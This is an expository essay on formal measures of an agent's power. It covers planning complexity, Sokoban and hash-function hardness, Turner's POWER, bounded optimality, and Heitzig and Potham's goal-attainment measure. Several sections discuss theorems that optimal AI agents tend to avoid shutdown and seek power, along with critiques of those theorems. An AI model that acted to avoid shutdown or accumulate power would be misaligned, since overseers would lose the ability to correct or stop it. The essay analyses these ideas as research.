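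The first part of the proof shows that planning is in PSPACE. With $n$ facts there are $2^n$ states, and a shortest plan never visits a state twice, so it has fewer than $2^n$ steps. An algorithm can look for such a plan by trying each possible halfway state and checking both halves of the plan in the same way, which requires storing only about $n$ states at a time. In the second part, Bylander translates any computation with limited memory into a planning problem. The facts record what is in the computer's memory, a few actions carry out each step, and a plan exists exactly when the computation ends in "yes".

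He then restricted the actions to see when planning gets easier:

| Restriction on the actions | Is there any plan? | Is there a plan of at most $k$ steps? |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Two preconditions and two effects each | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Effects only make facts true | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preconditions only require facts to be true, one effect each | Polynomial | NP-complete |
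| No preconditions | Polynomial | NP-complete |

The last column matters for empowerment, which concerns where the agent can be after a given number of steps. Stacking toy blocks shows the difference between finding any plan and finding the shortest. With ten blocks, Bylander's encoding has 110 facts and 900 actions, but anyone can solve the problem by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

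Some plans are hard only because they are long. For example, suppose an agent faces a row of 40 switches. It can flip the first switch at any time, but it can flip any other switch only when the one just before it is on and all the switches before that one are off. Getting from "all off" to "only the last one on" takes $2^{40}-1$ flips, more than a trillion. Choosing each flip takes little thought, because at most two are available and one of them undoes the previous flip. With a horizon of a thousand steps, empowerment correctly excludes the final state, since the agent can't reach it in that time.

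Bäckström and Jonsson separate the two kinds of difficulty by lengthening the input in proportion to the permitted length of the plan, so that long plans no longer make a problem hard by themselves. Planning is then NP-complete if each step is easy to check. This result is more relevant to empowerment because empowerment's horizon already limits the length of the plan.

The puzzle game Sokoban shows that planning can be hard even when the rules are simple. The player walks around a warehouse and pushes boxes onto storage squares, one box at a time, and cannot pull them. According to *Pushing Blocks*, Dorit Dor and Uri Zwick showed that the game is NP-hard. Culberson (1997) then determined its exact complexity class in *Sokoban is PSPACE-complete*. He designed small arrangements of walls and boxes, including one that the player can pass through in only one direction without getting a box stuck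 for good, and another that can be open or closed and keeps its state. Together, these arrangements simulate a computer with limited memory, and the level has a solution exactly when that computer accepts its input.

### Worst cases and the case at hand

Culberson notes that most of his constructions don't look much like popular Sokoban levels. In his solutions, no box moves more than a push or two away from its final square, whereas boxes in popular levels usually have to travel some distance. PSPACE-completeness only means that some levels are hard, and those need not be the levels people play.

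Programs have become very good at solving the Sokoban levels that people play. *Building and Solving Sokoban* quotes an estimate of $10^{98}$ for the size of the search space on a 20-by-20 board. Sokoban Solver Statistics' *XSokoban* lists results for a well-known collection of 90 levels. An early program solved 57 of them, the first published program to solve all 90 did so in 2020, and three others have done so since. All 90 levels have their storage squares together in a corner or a single room, and many programs have special methods for this layout, so their success is only weak evidence about levels with other layouts.

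This is also true of planning in general. Bäckström and Jonsson note that many AI researchers find the complexity results disappointing or irrelevant, because most benchmark problems are NP-complete or easier and many planners work well on them. Bylander suggests looking at average running time instead of worst-case running time. He cites evidence that NP-complete problems are hard only within narrow ranges, and his other work, in which most planning problems drawn from certain distributions can be solved efficiently.

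A problem can also be hard in practice without being among the hardest in its class. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-complete, yet the difficulty of factoring stops the agent from opening the door with the printed number. A lock needs a problem that is hard for nearly every code the manufacturer might choose, and a proof of worst-case hardness doesn't guarantee that.

These results are also hard to apply to a single agent, because they describe how the work grows over an endless family of larger and larger problems, and a single problem has a fixed size. Aaronson discusses chess in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. Perfect play on an $n \times n$ board is infeasible as $n$ increases, but on the ordinary board it takes something like $10^{60}$ steps, which is a constant and so counts as polynomial. Comparing $10^{60}$ steps with the number the agent can carry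 out shows whether a particular method of playing chess is feasible. It doesn't define which outcomes are feasible, because for a single problem there is always a much faster program.

### The program that already contains the answer

Suppose a lock's code is 274915. The program "type 274915" is a few bytes long and runs almost instantly. It exists whether or not anyone knows the code, just as the number 274915 does.

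We could define an outcome as feasible if some program of at most $m$ bits can bring it about within $t$ seconds. Writing down a sequence of $n$ actions takes about $n \log_2 |A|$ bits. If $m$ is slightly larger than this and $t$ is long enough to print the sequence, every reachable state is feasible, because some program prints the right sequence for it. For 15 steps with 12 actions, the program needs about 54 bits plus a little overhead. For the machine that applies a one-way permutation, it needs 128 bits plus overhead, and the "feasible" capacity is still 128 bits.

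A stricter limit on program size doesn't help, because it restricts how long the answer can be, which has nothing to do with how hard the answer is to find. There are fewer than $2^{65}$ programs of at most 64 bits, so a 64-bit limit excludes nearly all the final states of the permutation machine. But it excludes exactly as many on the machine that copies whatever the agent types, where reaching a chosen state takes no skill.

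Cryptographers have had the same problem with hash functions. A hash function such as SHA-1 turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length, and people rely on it because nobody should be able to find a collision, meaning two different messages with the same output. Collisions must exist because there are more messages than outputs. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that there is therefore always a short, fast program that prints a collision, because the two messages can be written into it. So the claim that no efficient program finds a collision is false. People mean that nobody knows such a program, and Rogaway observes that this seems impossible to state mathematically.

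Rogaway's remedy is to change the form of the theorems that use the hash function, without defining what it means for the function to be "secure". A traditional theorem has the form "if an effective attack on this protocol exists, then an effective program for finding collisions exists". This is worthless for a single fixed hash function, because such a program exists whether or not the protocol can be attacked. Rogaway instead gives an explicit reduction, a written-out procedure that turns any attack on the protocol into a program for finding collisions. The theorem then becomes "if you know how to break the protocol, you know how to find collisions". In a stronger version, you only need access to the attack, for instance as a sealed device, even if you don't know how it works.

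One of his examples is a digital signature scheme that can sign only short messages. To sign a long message, people hash it first and sign the hash. Suppose a forger $A$ can ask for signatures on messages of its choice and then sometimes produces a valid signature on a new message. There are two cases. If the new message has the same hash as one of the signed messages, the pair is a collision, and a procedure $C$ that runs the forger and watches for this will find it. Otherwise the forger has signed a new hash, and a procedure $B$ can use this as a forgery against the original scheme. The success probabilities satisfy

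$$P(B) + P(C) \ge P(A).$$

If the forger succeeds one time in ten, then $B$ or $C$ succeeds at least one time in twenty. Rogaway writes out both procedures and shows that neither takes much longer than the forger and the signature scheme it runs. The proof doesn't depend on collisions being hard to find, so anyone who believes nobody can find them has a reason to trust the signatures.

The same argument applies to agents. Suppose an agent can produce chosen states on the permutation machine with probability $p$. Anyone with access to the agent can then invert $f$ with the same probability by naming a target and reading what the agent types. So if nobody can invert $f$, nobody has such an agent. The hardness proofs for planning also contain explicit reductions. Given a program that quickly solves every Sokoban level, one could use Culberson's construction to apply it to any other problem in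 PSPACE.

However, an explicit reduction compares two abilities, while a measure of power has to apply to a single agent. Rogaway accepts the corresponding gap in his own field. He doesn't define when a fixed hash function is collision-resistant or explain how to recognise one. He is also concerned with what humanity as a whole knows, whereas power differs from one agent to another. The owner of the lock has the program "type 274915" and can open the door, so a definition that banned programs containing the answer would wrongly imply that she can't.

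### Requiring success on many problems

Another way to exclude the trivial program is to require answers for infinitely many cases. Aaronson's slogan for dealing with logical omniscience is "fight omniscience with infinity". Anyone can memorise that $1591 = 43 \times 37$, but no finite program can contain the factors of every number. Rogaway applies the same idea to hash functions whose output can have any length. A single program that must find collisions for every length cannot have them all built in, so the ordinary definition of security works again.

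An agent in front of a door doesn't face infinitely many doors, but it is enough to use a large finite collection. Fix the agent's program $\mathcal{A}$ first, then draw a problem $x$ at random from a distribution $D$, and measure

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{A}(x) \text{ succeeds on } x\right].$$

For the door with the printed number, $x$ is the number. A one-terabyte program can hold at most 400 billion six-digit codes, while the manufacturer could have printed any of more than $10^{600}$ products of two large primes. A list of answers is therefore practically useless, and a program needs a method to do much better than guessing. The traditional definition for hash functions has the same form. It fixes the program that looks for collisions, then picks a function at random from a family.

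Rogaway objects that this definition doesn't describe what happened. The American standards institute NIST published one function, SHA-1, and never indicated that it had drawn the function at random from a family. The lock on a particular door is likewise just one lock, and the analyst has to decide which others to group it with. An agent's success rate can depend heavily on that choice, not only on the agent and the door. A program that always types 000000 opens one lock in a million if the codes are uniformly random, but one in ten if a tenth of the locks still have 000000 as their factory setting.

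The owner of the lock learned her code before the evaluation, so her program already depends on this particular lock. If the analyst replaces the lock with a random one, the measurement leaves out what she knows. To include it, the analyst has to keep the lock fixed and vary something else.

When an agent could have many different goals in the same world, the analyst can vary the goal. On the permutation machine, the function $f$ stays fixed and the target state is random, so a program that contains the right string for one target gets almost no credit. A door that either opens or stays shut allows too few goals for this, so the analyst has to consider other doors or look at how the agent got its program. Bounded optimality, the standard of being the best program a given machine can run, also needs a range of problems, because the best program for a single known lock just prints the lock's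 code.

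## Measuring the power of an algorithm instead of the best policy

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a measure of power that uses no information theory but has the same problem as capacity, so the problem doesn't come from measuring influence in bits. The paper defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and measures it by averaging how well an agent could do at each of them.

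### Average optimal value

A goal here is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number $R(s)$ to every state. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The value $V_R^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$. If $D$ is a probability distribution over goals, the average optimal value of $s$ is

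$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s)\right].$$

Turner and colleagues make two adjustments. They subtract $R(s)$, because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and they rescale the result so that it stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. They call the adjusted quantity POWER:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s) - R(s)\right].$$

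When $\gamma$ is very close to 1, only the agent's final state matters. Suppose the agent can reach $k$ final states and must stay in the one it picks, and that the states' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of the $k$ rewards is below $x$ with probability $x^k$, so its mean is $k/(k+1)$. POWER is therefore 1/2 with one final state, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. If the world is deterministic, empowerment over those final states is $\log_2 k$, so both measures depend only on $k$.

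Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment for reasons unrelated to computation. Empowerment requires a choice of horizon, and in one of their examples it keeps alternating between two values as the horizon grows. In another, two states have the same empowerment even though the agent can choose its intermediate and final stops independently from only one of them. They suggest that using whole trajectories might fix this, which is close to what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues later did.

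The maximum inside the brackets causes the problem for bounded agents because, for each goal, it is taken over all policies, including those the agent could not find. Turner and colleagues point out in an appendix that under some policy the reader chooses a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery.

### A dozen soldiers

Turner gave a more extreme example in a short talk in June 2020, published under his online name, TurnTrout. In it, a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. He argued that human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone looking at you. Nobody knows whether such a series exists, but if it does, an optimal policy for almost any goal would start with the twitches and then pursue the goal, so your average optimal value is still high.

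Turner's favourite solution was to ask how well *you* could achieve many goals. He models a person as a learning algorithm $A$ that takes a history of observations $h$ and a goal $R$ and returns a policy. He described the resulting measure in words, and as a formula it sits beside average optimal value like this:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s)\right]}_{\text{average optimal value}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V_R^{A(h,R)}(s)\right]}_{\text{average value for the algorithm } A}$$

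Here $s$ is the state at the end of the history $h$. The second formula has no maximum, because the algorithm supplies the policy.

Suppose a person can normally end up in any of ten final states, one of which is being dead. With uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, POWER is 10/11, or 0.91. An ordinary planner that knows how to reach each state also scores 0.91. Now suppose the soldiers arrive, exactly one of a million possible series of movements works, and the person has time for only one attempt.

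The best policy can still reach all ten final states, so POWER stays at 0.91 and empowerment stays at $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. An algorithm that has no idea which series works gets shot 999,999 times in a million. Its average value drops to 0.50, the same as for somebody who is already dead. (It isn't zero because a randomly drawn goal gives being dead an average reward of one half.)

In this example, POWER is merely too high. Turner and colleagues' appendix has another where it also ranks two states in the wrong order for a bounded agent. The agent has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions to choose from. In the left state, half of them lead to one final state and half to another. In the right state, one action leads to a first final state, one to a second, and all the rest to a third. An agent that learns by trying random actions soon discovers everything except the two rare actions, which it will almost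 certainly never hit upon. With uniform rewards, the values are:

| | Left state | Right state |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable final states | 2 | 3 |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Average value for the agent that hasn't found the rare actions | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An agent that wants as much POWER as possible should go right, but this agent can do more if it goes left.

### What the algorithm needs as input

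Daniel Filan, an AI researcher in the audience, objected that trained agents often don't take a goal as a separate input. A network trained on an Atari game just plays that game. It may have a goal somewhere in its weights, but $A(h,R)$ requires a goal that can be replaced. Turner agreed that this would be a problem for anyone trying to implement the measure, but defended the measure as a conceptual tool for understanding what people mean by power.

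The later paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) treats training as a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The reward function can then vary in the formula, but the formula measures what the training process could have produced, and a finished network may be unable to do most of it. The original formula fits better when a user states the objective in ordinary words, as with the language agents described in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025).

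Ben Pace thought that the argument relied heavily on the notion of an attainable policy, and he couldn't say which solutions a human can find. Turner suggested giving the algorithm a limited history or stopping its search after a certain time, but said that he had no clean answers yet. The formula doesn't need a definition of "findable", because anyone who has specified $A$ can run it and see what it does. But Turner's description of $A$, an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, is too vague to settle the soldiers example. Two algorithms can be equally intelligent on average while only one has the right twitches stored in memory, and that one scores 0.91.

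Unlike on the permutation machine, averaging over goals doesn't remove this advantage, because the same series of twitches works for nearly every goal. If the person knows the series, 0.91 is the right score. The analyst therefore has to know what this particular person knows, not just how intelligent they are.

Oliver Habryka objected to the averaging itself, because a distribution of strange goals that favour being switched off would give the highest score to an agent whose only option is being switched off. Turner replied that one could use a neutral distribution over a finite set of states, such as independent and identically distributed rewards. Turner and colleagues also have an argument that works for any bounded distribution. It compares two states, one of which offers a copy of everything the other offers, and more. They show that, among all the rearrangements of which states get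 which rewards, at least as many favour the state that offers more as favour the other. They acknowledge that this counts every rearrangement equally, even though some may be more likely than others.

A goal drawn from a neutral distribution can be too long for a bounded agent to read, a difficulty that an ideal agent doesn't have. For the panel of 100 switches, a list of independent rewards would contain about $10^{30}$ numbers, far too many for any person to take in. The goals a person could receive have short descriptions, such as "turn on every second switch", and the analyst has to decide how likely each one is.

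Rob Miles asked how power could ever change over time, since a person who is locked in a box but can think of a good way out seems to have the power already. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. He replied that agents with consistent beliefs don't expect to gain power on average, but surprises can still change how much they have. If escaping is too hard for the person in the box and someone lets them out, they gain power at that moment.

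So the algorithm's score can rise when a door opens, even though average optimal value might already have counted the escape. But the score also depends on when the algorithm has to commit to a policy. If it can keep computing while it is in the box, its score already includes plans it will work out later.

### The best program and uncertain mathematics

An older proposal keeps the maximum but takes it over programs. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), start from a machine $M$ with a given speed and memory. Let $L_M$ be the set of programs that it can run, and let $V(\ell, M, E)$ be the expected performance of program $\ell$ in the environments $E$. A bounded-optimal program is

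$$\ell^{*} = \arg\max_{\ell \in L_M} V(\ell, M, E).$$

The time a program spends thinking affects how well it does, because the world keeps changing in the meantime. A chess program that would find the best move only after its clock has run out loses the game. Every program in the comparison can also run on the machine, so the standard never requires a calculation the machine couldn't complete, which makes it a useful target for a designer.

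When bounded optimality is used to measure the power of an existing agent, it still gives credit for knowledge the agent doesn't have. In the example of the soldiers, the best program already contains the twitches. In Turner and colleagues' example, specifying one of the $10^{10^{10}}$ actions takes about $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ bits, or 4 gigabytes, unless the action has a shorter description. A machine with 1 gigabyte of memory generally can't store either of the two rare actions. A machine with 10 gigabytes can store both, so its best program reaches all three final states on the right, though the installed program may be able to reach only one of them.

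Stored answers are less useful across a broad range of environments, as with the door codes. But the best program for a broad range is still one among an enormous number of possible programs, and perhaps nobody knows how to write it. Because exact bounded optimality is hard to achieve, Russell and Subramanian also defined an asymptotic version. A program qualifies if, on a machine faster by some constant factor, it does as well as the best program does on the original machine.

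An agent that reasons under logical uncertainty assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or refuted. This corrects the agent's beliefs but doesn't change the set of policies. In the example of the door with the printed number, it provides the probabilities we lacked when we tried to average over codes, so the averaged capacity can rise from zero to one bit as the agent works out the code.

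*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes one way to assign those probabilities, using an algorithm that sets them like prices in a betting market. Its defining property is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. For example, if no efficient method can predict a long sequence of digits, the algorithm's probabilities approach the frequencies of the digits. The guarantee holds in the long run and implies little about a single case, such as one door. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, so it doesn't describe any real agent.

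Even if the analyst knew the agent's probabilities exactly, capacity would measure how much influence the agent believes it has. Suppose the agent is wrongly certain that the code is 000000. It believes one action opens the door and the others don't, so its averaged capacity is one bit, but the code it enters is wrong and it stays outside. The analyst has to check the agent's beliefs against what happens when it acts. The formula for an algorithm's average value includes this check automatically.

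### Theorems about optimal policies

Turner and colleagues introduced POWER to prove theorems about how agents with unknown goals behave. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and everything it could do on the left has a counterpart on the right, which also offers further options. They prove that, under some technical conditions, going right is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as going left. When $\gamma$ is 1, this implies that optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state that they can't leave. The result isn't true by definition, since in one small environment the state with the higher POWER (3/4 compared with 2/3) is the better choice for only a third of goals. For the others it is a detour.

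The theorems are about optimal policies, so the gap affects what they predict for bounded agents. In the earlier world with the two rare actions, suppose the agent starts at the fork, with two final states on the left and three on the right. Each of the five is equally likely to be the best, so the optimal policy goes right for three goals in five. The bounded agent knows both final states on the left but only one on the right, so it goes left for two goals in three.

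Turner and Tadepalli set out to avoid assuming that the agent acts optimally. In their version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can be eaten by a ghost or can survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. If a utility function ranks the ghost highest, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's or the apple's produces a function that favours that fruit instead. Among the rearrangements of the same utilities, those that favour survival therefore outnumber those that favour death by at least two to one.

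This kind of argument also works for decision rules that don't maximise utility. A rule that always chose the worst outcome would also change its choice after a swap, and a player who picks at random survives two times in three whatever the utilities are. The argument fails for a player who always goes to the ghost. In general, a rule is retargetable from a set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if rearranging its parameters can turn every choice of $A$ over $B$ into a choice of $B$ over $A$. If there are $n$ suitable rearrangements for each such case and they never produce the same parameters twice, parameter settings that favour $B$ outnumber those that favour $A$ by at least $n$ to one.

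This covers many agents that are far from optimal, but findability still matters. The bounded agent at the fork never uses the rare actions, however its rewards are rearranged, so it is not retargetable from the two outcomes on the left to the three on the right. It is retargetable in the opposite direction, because swapping the reward of the one known outcome on the right with that of either outcome on the left sends it left. The theorem correctly predicts that it tends to go left. Applying the theorem requires counting only the outcomes that a change of goal can steer the agent towards, which may be fewer than the outcomes that exist.

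Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the result to real agents on the grounds that gaining power lets an agent bring about far more outcomes. The prediction covers only agents intelligent enough to optimise their reward capably, and it holds only to the extent that learned policies optimise the reward they were trained on. An agent that couldn't use the power it gained would meet neither condition.

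Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that these theorems give little support to the claim that AI systems will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. None of his five objections is about how hard it is to find an optimal policy. The closest is what he calls the wise fool problem: the agents are supposed to be clever enough to overpower humanity, but they are modeled with simple reinforcement learning, which leaves out how a sophisticated agent might reason about whether it should. Defining power as a maximum over policies makes these agents unrealistic in another way, because it assumes they never overlook a plan.

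Another of Thorstad's examples is a problem for any measure that counts outcomes. Replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. With uniform rewards, a single shutdown state has a POWER of 0.50, while 99 harmless states that the agent can choose between and stay in have a POWER of 0.99. Thorstad has sympathy for the possible reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states are all much the same, but this reply gives up counting states as a way of predicting what agents do. Replacing the best policy with an algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because even a very limited algorithm can learn its way around Dreamland.

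Tarsney defends the weaker claim that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. He measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus at least one more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. In most real choices, though, each option has some lotteries the other lacks, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict choices without more information about the goals.

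His proof uses two options. With ten possible outcomes, the first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/9 from the first and 1/4 from the second. Both agents know exactly what they can do, so better algorithms wouldn't produce a complete ranking either.

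Tarsney's lotteries also include every strategy in the decision tree, however hard it is to find. He thinks his results are more informative about agents with a chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. But an agent at the permutation machine already has absolute power over the final state by this definition, although its chance of producing a chosen state is about $2^{-88}$. Tarsney also counts thinking harder as a way to gain power, by treating what the agent will learn as a chance event. For the door with the printed number, this works only if the agent gives positive probabilities to wrong codes, so his approach needs logical uncertainty too.

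### Keeping the maximum as an upper bound

There is still a good reason to keep the maximum. For every goal, no algorithm does better than the best policy, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V_R^{A(h,R)}(s)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[\max_{\pi} V_R^{\pi}(s)\right]$$

whatever $A$ is. This is useful when nobody knows how capable an agent is or when it keeps improving. At the fork with five final states, an agent that acts at random has an average value of 0.50. Once it has learned everything except the rare actions this rises to 0.75, and with full knowledge it would be 0.83. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would soon be out of date, while POWER is 0.83 throughout. Pace made a related point at the talk when he said that he didn't know how to tell when an AI system would become able to take more control of the world. With the maximum, an evaluator doesn't have to predict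 that moment.

However, the bound is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it. An analyst who had never thought of the twitches would leave them out and calculate that even an optimal policy gets shot. Approximation can also make the bound too low, since a tree search like the one Salge and colleagues used may underestimate what a clever agent can do if it stops too early.

A correct bound can still be too loose to compare situations. For the agent that hasn't found the rare actions, the limits are 0.67 on the left and 0.75 on the right, but the actual values are 0.67 and 0.50. The right side has the higher limit and the lower actual value, and the limits alone don't show this.

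Changes in power raise the same difficulty, because the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the change. In an AXRP podcast interview, Turner describes attainable utility preservation, a method that penalises an AI system for changing its ability to achieve a range of goals, compared with doing nothing. If the method used the best possible policies, summoning the soldiers would incur no penalty, because the system's POWER would be 0.91 before and after.

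Overestimating an AI system's power is a safe mistake if the worry is that it has too much, since the result is unnecessary caution. But if the worry is that people have too little power, overestimating it can hide the loss. The power of the person facing the soldiers should therefore be measured by what they can actually achieve, as in Heitzig and Potham's measure, which is based on people's chances of attaining their goals.

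## Goal attainment and its relation to capacity

Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power by how many different goals the person could attain, with partial credit for goals the person would attain only some of the time. They designed the measure for an AI assistant, or "robot", that should keep people powerful without knowing what they want. Like Turner's average value for an algorithm, the score depends on how the person would actually behave. However, the goals are simpler than reward functions. Each goal is a set of states, and the person attains it once the world enters one of them.

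### Adding up the goals

The capability $C_g(s)$ is the probability that a person in state $s$ attains the goal $g$ when pursuing it, with a discount for delay. It follows from the capabilities one step later:

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g,\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(s')\right] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

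The average is taken over the possible next states $s'$, given how the person acts when pursuing $g$ and how the robot and everyone else act. Heitzig and Potham keep the discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 because goals can become irrelevant over time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow $\gamma = 1$, which makes capability equal to attainment probability. The examples below use $\gamma = 1$ unless otherwise stated.

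Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals that the person might have:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The subscript $h$ stands for "human" and distinguishes this quantity from mutual information. Someone who can attain any of $k$ goals with certainty, and no others, has $\log_2 k$ bits. The regular customer at the jukebox with 100 unlabelled buttons therefore has 6.64 bits, which is also the capacity.

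The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) determines how much unreliable goals count. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, whatever $\zeta$ is. Suppose instead that they can only choose which of two coins to toss, and that the coins lead to four different outcomes in all. They can then attain any one of four goals with probability 1/2. With $\zeta = 1$ the sum is 2, so the power is again one bit, but with $\zeta = 2$ the sum is 1, so the power is zero.

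### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from seven axioms. In outline, the argument goes like this:

- The names of the goals don't matter, and raising any capability raises power. If a goal is equally attainable in two situations, it has no effect on which of them gives more power. Together with continuity, these requirements make power an increasing function of a sum with one term per goal.
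- Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, so its term is zero.
- Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, so the terms must grow faster than capability does.
- Discounting every capability by the same factor doesn't change which situation gives more power. This leaves only terms proportional to $C_g^{\zeta}$, with $\zeta$ above 1.
- The person's power in two unrelated situations is the sum of their power in each, which requires a logarithm.

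Six more axioms concern capability itself. They imply that a person's capability depends on the average of some increasing function of the next state's capability, but they don't determine which function. Heitzig and Potham pick the simplest one and call this a pragmatic choice.

The axioms don't fix $\zeta$ either. Heitzig and Potham suggest $\zeta = 2$, partly for reasons of symmetry. Suppose there are $k$ possible outcomes and each is a goal. A person who fully controls the outcome has $\log_2 k$ bits. If all outcomes are equally likely whatever the person does, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits, which is $-\log_2 k$ when $\zeta = 2$. This symmetry isn't evidence about how much people lose when an outcome becomes less reliable.

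Individual power can be negative in this case because the capabilities sum to less than 1. Heitzig and Potham normally rule this out by requiring every state, including the current one, to satisfy at least one possible goal. The goal that the current state satisfies adds 1 to the sum, so power never falls below zero. They drop this requirement when they compare their measure with capacity, and it does not apply in the comparisons below either.

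### How bounded rationality enters

To calculate a capability, the robot needs a model of how the person would pursue each goal. In Heitzig and Potham's example model, the person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise chooses an action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(a)}$, where $Q(a)$ is the value of the action for the goal and $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. With $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and with a very large $\beta$ the person nearly always picks the best one. In a version for worlds that people can only partly see, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* also lets behaviour depend on what the person has observed, so learning a fact can change their power.

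This model describes a person who makes random mistakes, which isn't the same as a person who can't work out the answer. Consider again the two machines with 128-bit keyboards, one of which copies the typed string while the other applies a one-way permutation $f$. For any target state, each machine has one right string, with a value of 1, and all the other strings have a value of 0. The model therefore gives the same chance of success on both:

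$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + 2^{128} - 1}.$$

An agent that can make $2^{40}$ trial runs succeeds on the permutation machine about as often as the model predicts for $\beta \approx 28$. On the copying machine it succeeds every time, and the model needs a $\beta$ of around 100 to match that. Heitzig and Potham allow $\beta$ to vary between states, so the robot could use both values, but it would have to know beforehand how hard each machine is. It could instead replace this model with the agent's actual search procedure. The formula for individual power works with any description of behaviour, but the description has to include whatever makes a goal hard to attain.

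### When individual power exceeds capacity

Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as large as capacity when the person makes a single choice, every outcome is a separate goal, $\zeta$ is 1, and the person always picks the action most likely to attain the goal. In the two-cell world where wind spoils one move in four, the person can reach each cell with probability 3/4, so individual power is $\log_2 1.5$, or 0.58 bits, while capacity is 0.19 bits.

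The proof is short for $\zeta = 1$. A rational person's capability for an outcome $s'$ is the highest probability that any action gives it, $\max_a p(s' \mid a)$. Let $Z$ be the sum of these capabilities, so that individual power is $\log_2 Z$. Dividing each capability by $Z$ gives a probability distribution $q$ over outcomes, and no action makes an outcome more than $Z$ times as likely as $q$ does. Comparing each action's outcomes with any fixed distribution, such as $q$, gives an upper limit on mutual information:

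$$I(A;S') \;\le\; \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s' \mid a)}{q(s')} \;\le\; \log_2 Z.$$

This holds however the person mixes their actions, so it also holds for the capacity. For larger values of $\zeta$, Heitzig and Potham prove a similar result in which capacity carries an extra penalty for noise.

The ordering can fail if the person is boundedly rational, because capability may then be far below the highest probability any action offers. A newcomer at the jukebox who hasn't tried any buttons gets a requested song one time in a hundred. The 100 capabilities add up to 1 at $\zeta = 1$, so the newcomer has zero bits of individual power, while the capacity is 6.64 bits. Memorising 30 buttons raises the newcomer's individual power to 4.95 bits.

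### Solved targets and fresh searches

The permutation machine has a capacity of 128 bits. Suppose that every final state is a goal and that an agent has a fixed table of $2^{40}$ strings and the states they lead to. The agent can attain $2^{40}$ goals with certainty and has practically no chance of attaining any of the others. A capability of 1 stays at 1 when raised to any power, so the agent's individual power is 40 bits for every $\zeta$.

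Now suppose that the agent keeps no table and tries $2^{40}$ random strings afresh for each target. Its capability is about $2^{-88}$ for every one of the $2^{128}$ goals, which gives

$$I_h \approx \log_2\left(2^{128}\times 2^{-88\zeta}\right) = 128 - 88\zeta.$$

This is 40 bits for $\zeta = 1$ and $-48$ bits for $\zeta = 2$. (If the agent's starting state also satisfied a possible goal, as Heitzig and Potham normally require, the result for $\zeta = 2$ would be practically zero.)

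| Agent and goals | $\zeta = 1$ | $\zeta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed table of $2^{40}$ solved targets, single states as goals | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Fresh random search, single states as goals | 40 bits | −48 bits |
| Fresh random search, patterns in the first 36 bits as goals | 36 bits | 36 bits |
| Fast method of inverting $f$, single states as goals | 128 bits | 128 bits |

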